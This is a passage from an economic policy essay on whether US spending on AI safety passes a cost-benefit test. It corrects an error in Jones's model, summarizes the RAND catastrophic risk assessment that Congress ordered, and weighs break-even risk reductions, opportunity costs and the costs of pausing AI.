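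The baseline result doesn't fit Jones's own figures. Lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, when GDP is $85,000 per person, costs about $134,000. In his March 2025 draft, the equation appears to count ten years of spending when it works out how far the risk falls, but only one year when it works out the cost. With all ten years included, even the first dollars return only about 40 cents each, and the best level of spending is zero. The other results come from the same equation, so they are probably too high as well. (The abstract of the published chapter, also by Jones, still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.)

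This correction doesn't show that AI safety is a waste of money, because the baseline is very pessimistic about small programs. In the baseline, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 800,000, a twelfth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley's figures require. In a simpler calculation by Jones, 1% more spending removes 0.01% of the risk. If the risk is 1%, that justifies total spending of about $1,000 per person, or $330 billion for the whole country. So one of Jones's assumptions about effectiveness justifies spending nothing and another justifies $330 billion, and no data exist to choose between them.

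### The assessment Congress ordered

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It called for estimates of each threat's likelihood where "reasonably feasible and credible". The agencies gave the job to a research center run by RAND, a think tank.

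*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an asteroid about 3 kilometers wide, large enough to devastate the world, hits about every 10 million years, and that a supervolcano erupts about every 15,000 years. It describes the likelihood of an AI catastrophe only as "deeply uncertain", with little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling. For nuclear war this century, it cites published probability estimates ranging from negligible to more than 80%.

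Willis and colleagues didn't make probabilities their main result because they would have low confidence in any estimate for new or poorly understood risks, even one from a structured survey of experts. They also say that ranking the six threats by probability would hide more than it revealed, because the threats arise in such different ways. They instead describe how each disaster could unfold, its effects on people, ecosystems and societies, and where someone could intervene. They recommend federal research to reduce the uncertainty, and plans and strategies for the risks that already have adequate evidence.

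Leaving the number out was honest, and a made-up one might have gained undeserved authority. But Congress can't avoid the issue when it sets a budget. If it refuses a $10 billion AI program on cost-benefit grounds, it is implicitly treating the likely reduction in risk as smaller than 1 in 65,000. The chance of a 3-kilometer asteroid impact in a decade is about one in a million, so to pass the test the AI program has to remove about 15 times as much risk as those asteroids pose. Nobody doubts the asteroid figure by a factor of 15, but estimates of the AI risk differ by far more than that.

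### Would anything pass?

A skeptic can object that almost any project can pass this kind of test, as long as its supporters name a large enough disaster. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a $1 million grant breaks even if it lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 1 in 650 million, and the sponsor of a useless project can always claim a reduction that small.

The test limits the costs that AI safety can justify, because Shulman and Thornley count only what Americans would pay for their own safety. By their cautious valuation, eliminating all the AI risk that Ord estimates for a decade would be worth about $6.8 trillion. A restriction on AI that cost 3% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8.4 trillion before discounting, so it would probably fail the test even if it eliminated all of that risk. Shulman and Thornley reject one longtermist argument partly because it has no such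 limit and could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

For small grants, the better reply is that breaking even isn't enough when other projects want the same money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparing for ordinary disasters prevented about $15 of damage. To match that return, the $10 billion AI program would have to cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 4,300, which is 2% of Ord's estimate and about half of the median superforecaster's. A funder who trusts the superforecasters should prefer flood defenses unless the AI program looks exceptionally good. Some critics also argue that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as invasions of privacy. (The program is too small for Martin and Pindyck's warning about combining precautions to matter.)

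The analysis must also include side effects, which can reverse the result. Suppose the program's safeguards reduce the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 20,000, but also help companies release powerful models sooner, which raises the probability by 1 in 25,000. The net reduction is 1 in 100,000, and the program fails the cost-benefit test.

Slowing AI down has the opposite side effect, since people would wait longer for its benefits. In a later presentation, Jones (2025) considered how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. If the benefit of extra money shrinks only slowly as people get richer, they should accept a 33% risk. If it shrinks faster, they should accept 2% or less, because people who already live well gain little from more consumption. But if AI also halved death rates, even some of these more cautious people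 should accept a risk of about 25%.

About 3 million Americans die each year, so halving the death rate would prevent roughly 1.5 million deaths in the first year. Suppose a pause delays AI by a year but lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. If there is more than a 12% chance that AI would otherwise have halved the death rate that year, the pause would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents. This comparison understates the benefit of the pause, because most people who die in a given year are old and a catastrophe would also kill the young. This drawback applies mainly to restrictions, since a research grant is unlikely to delay a cure for cancer.
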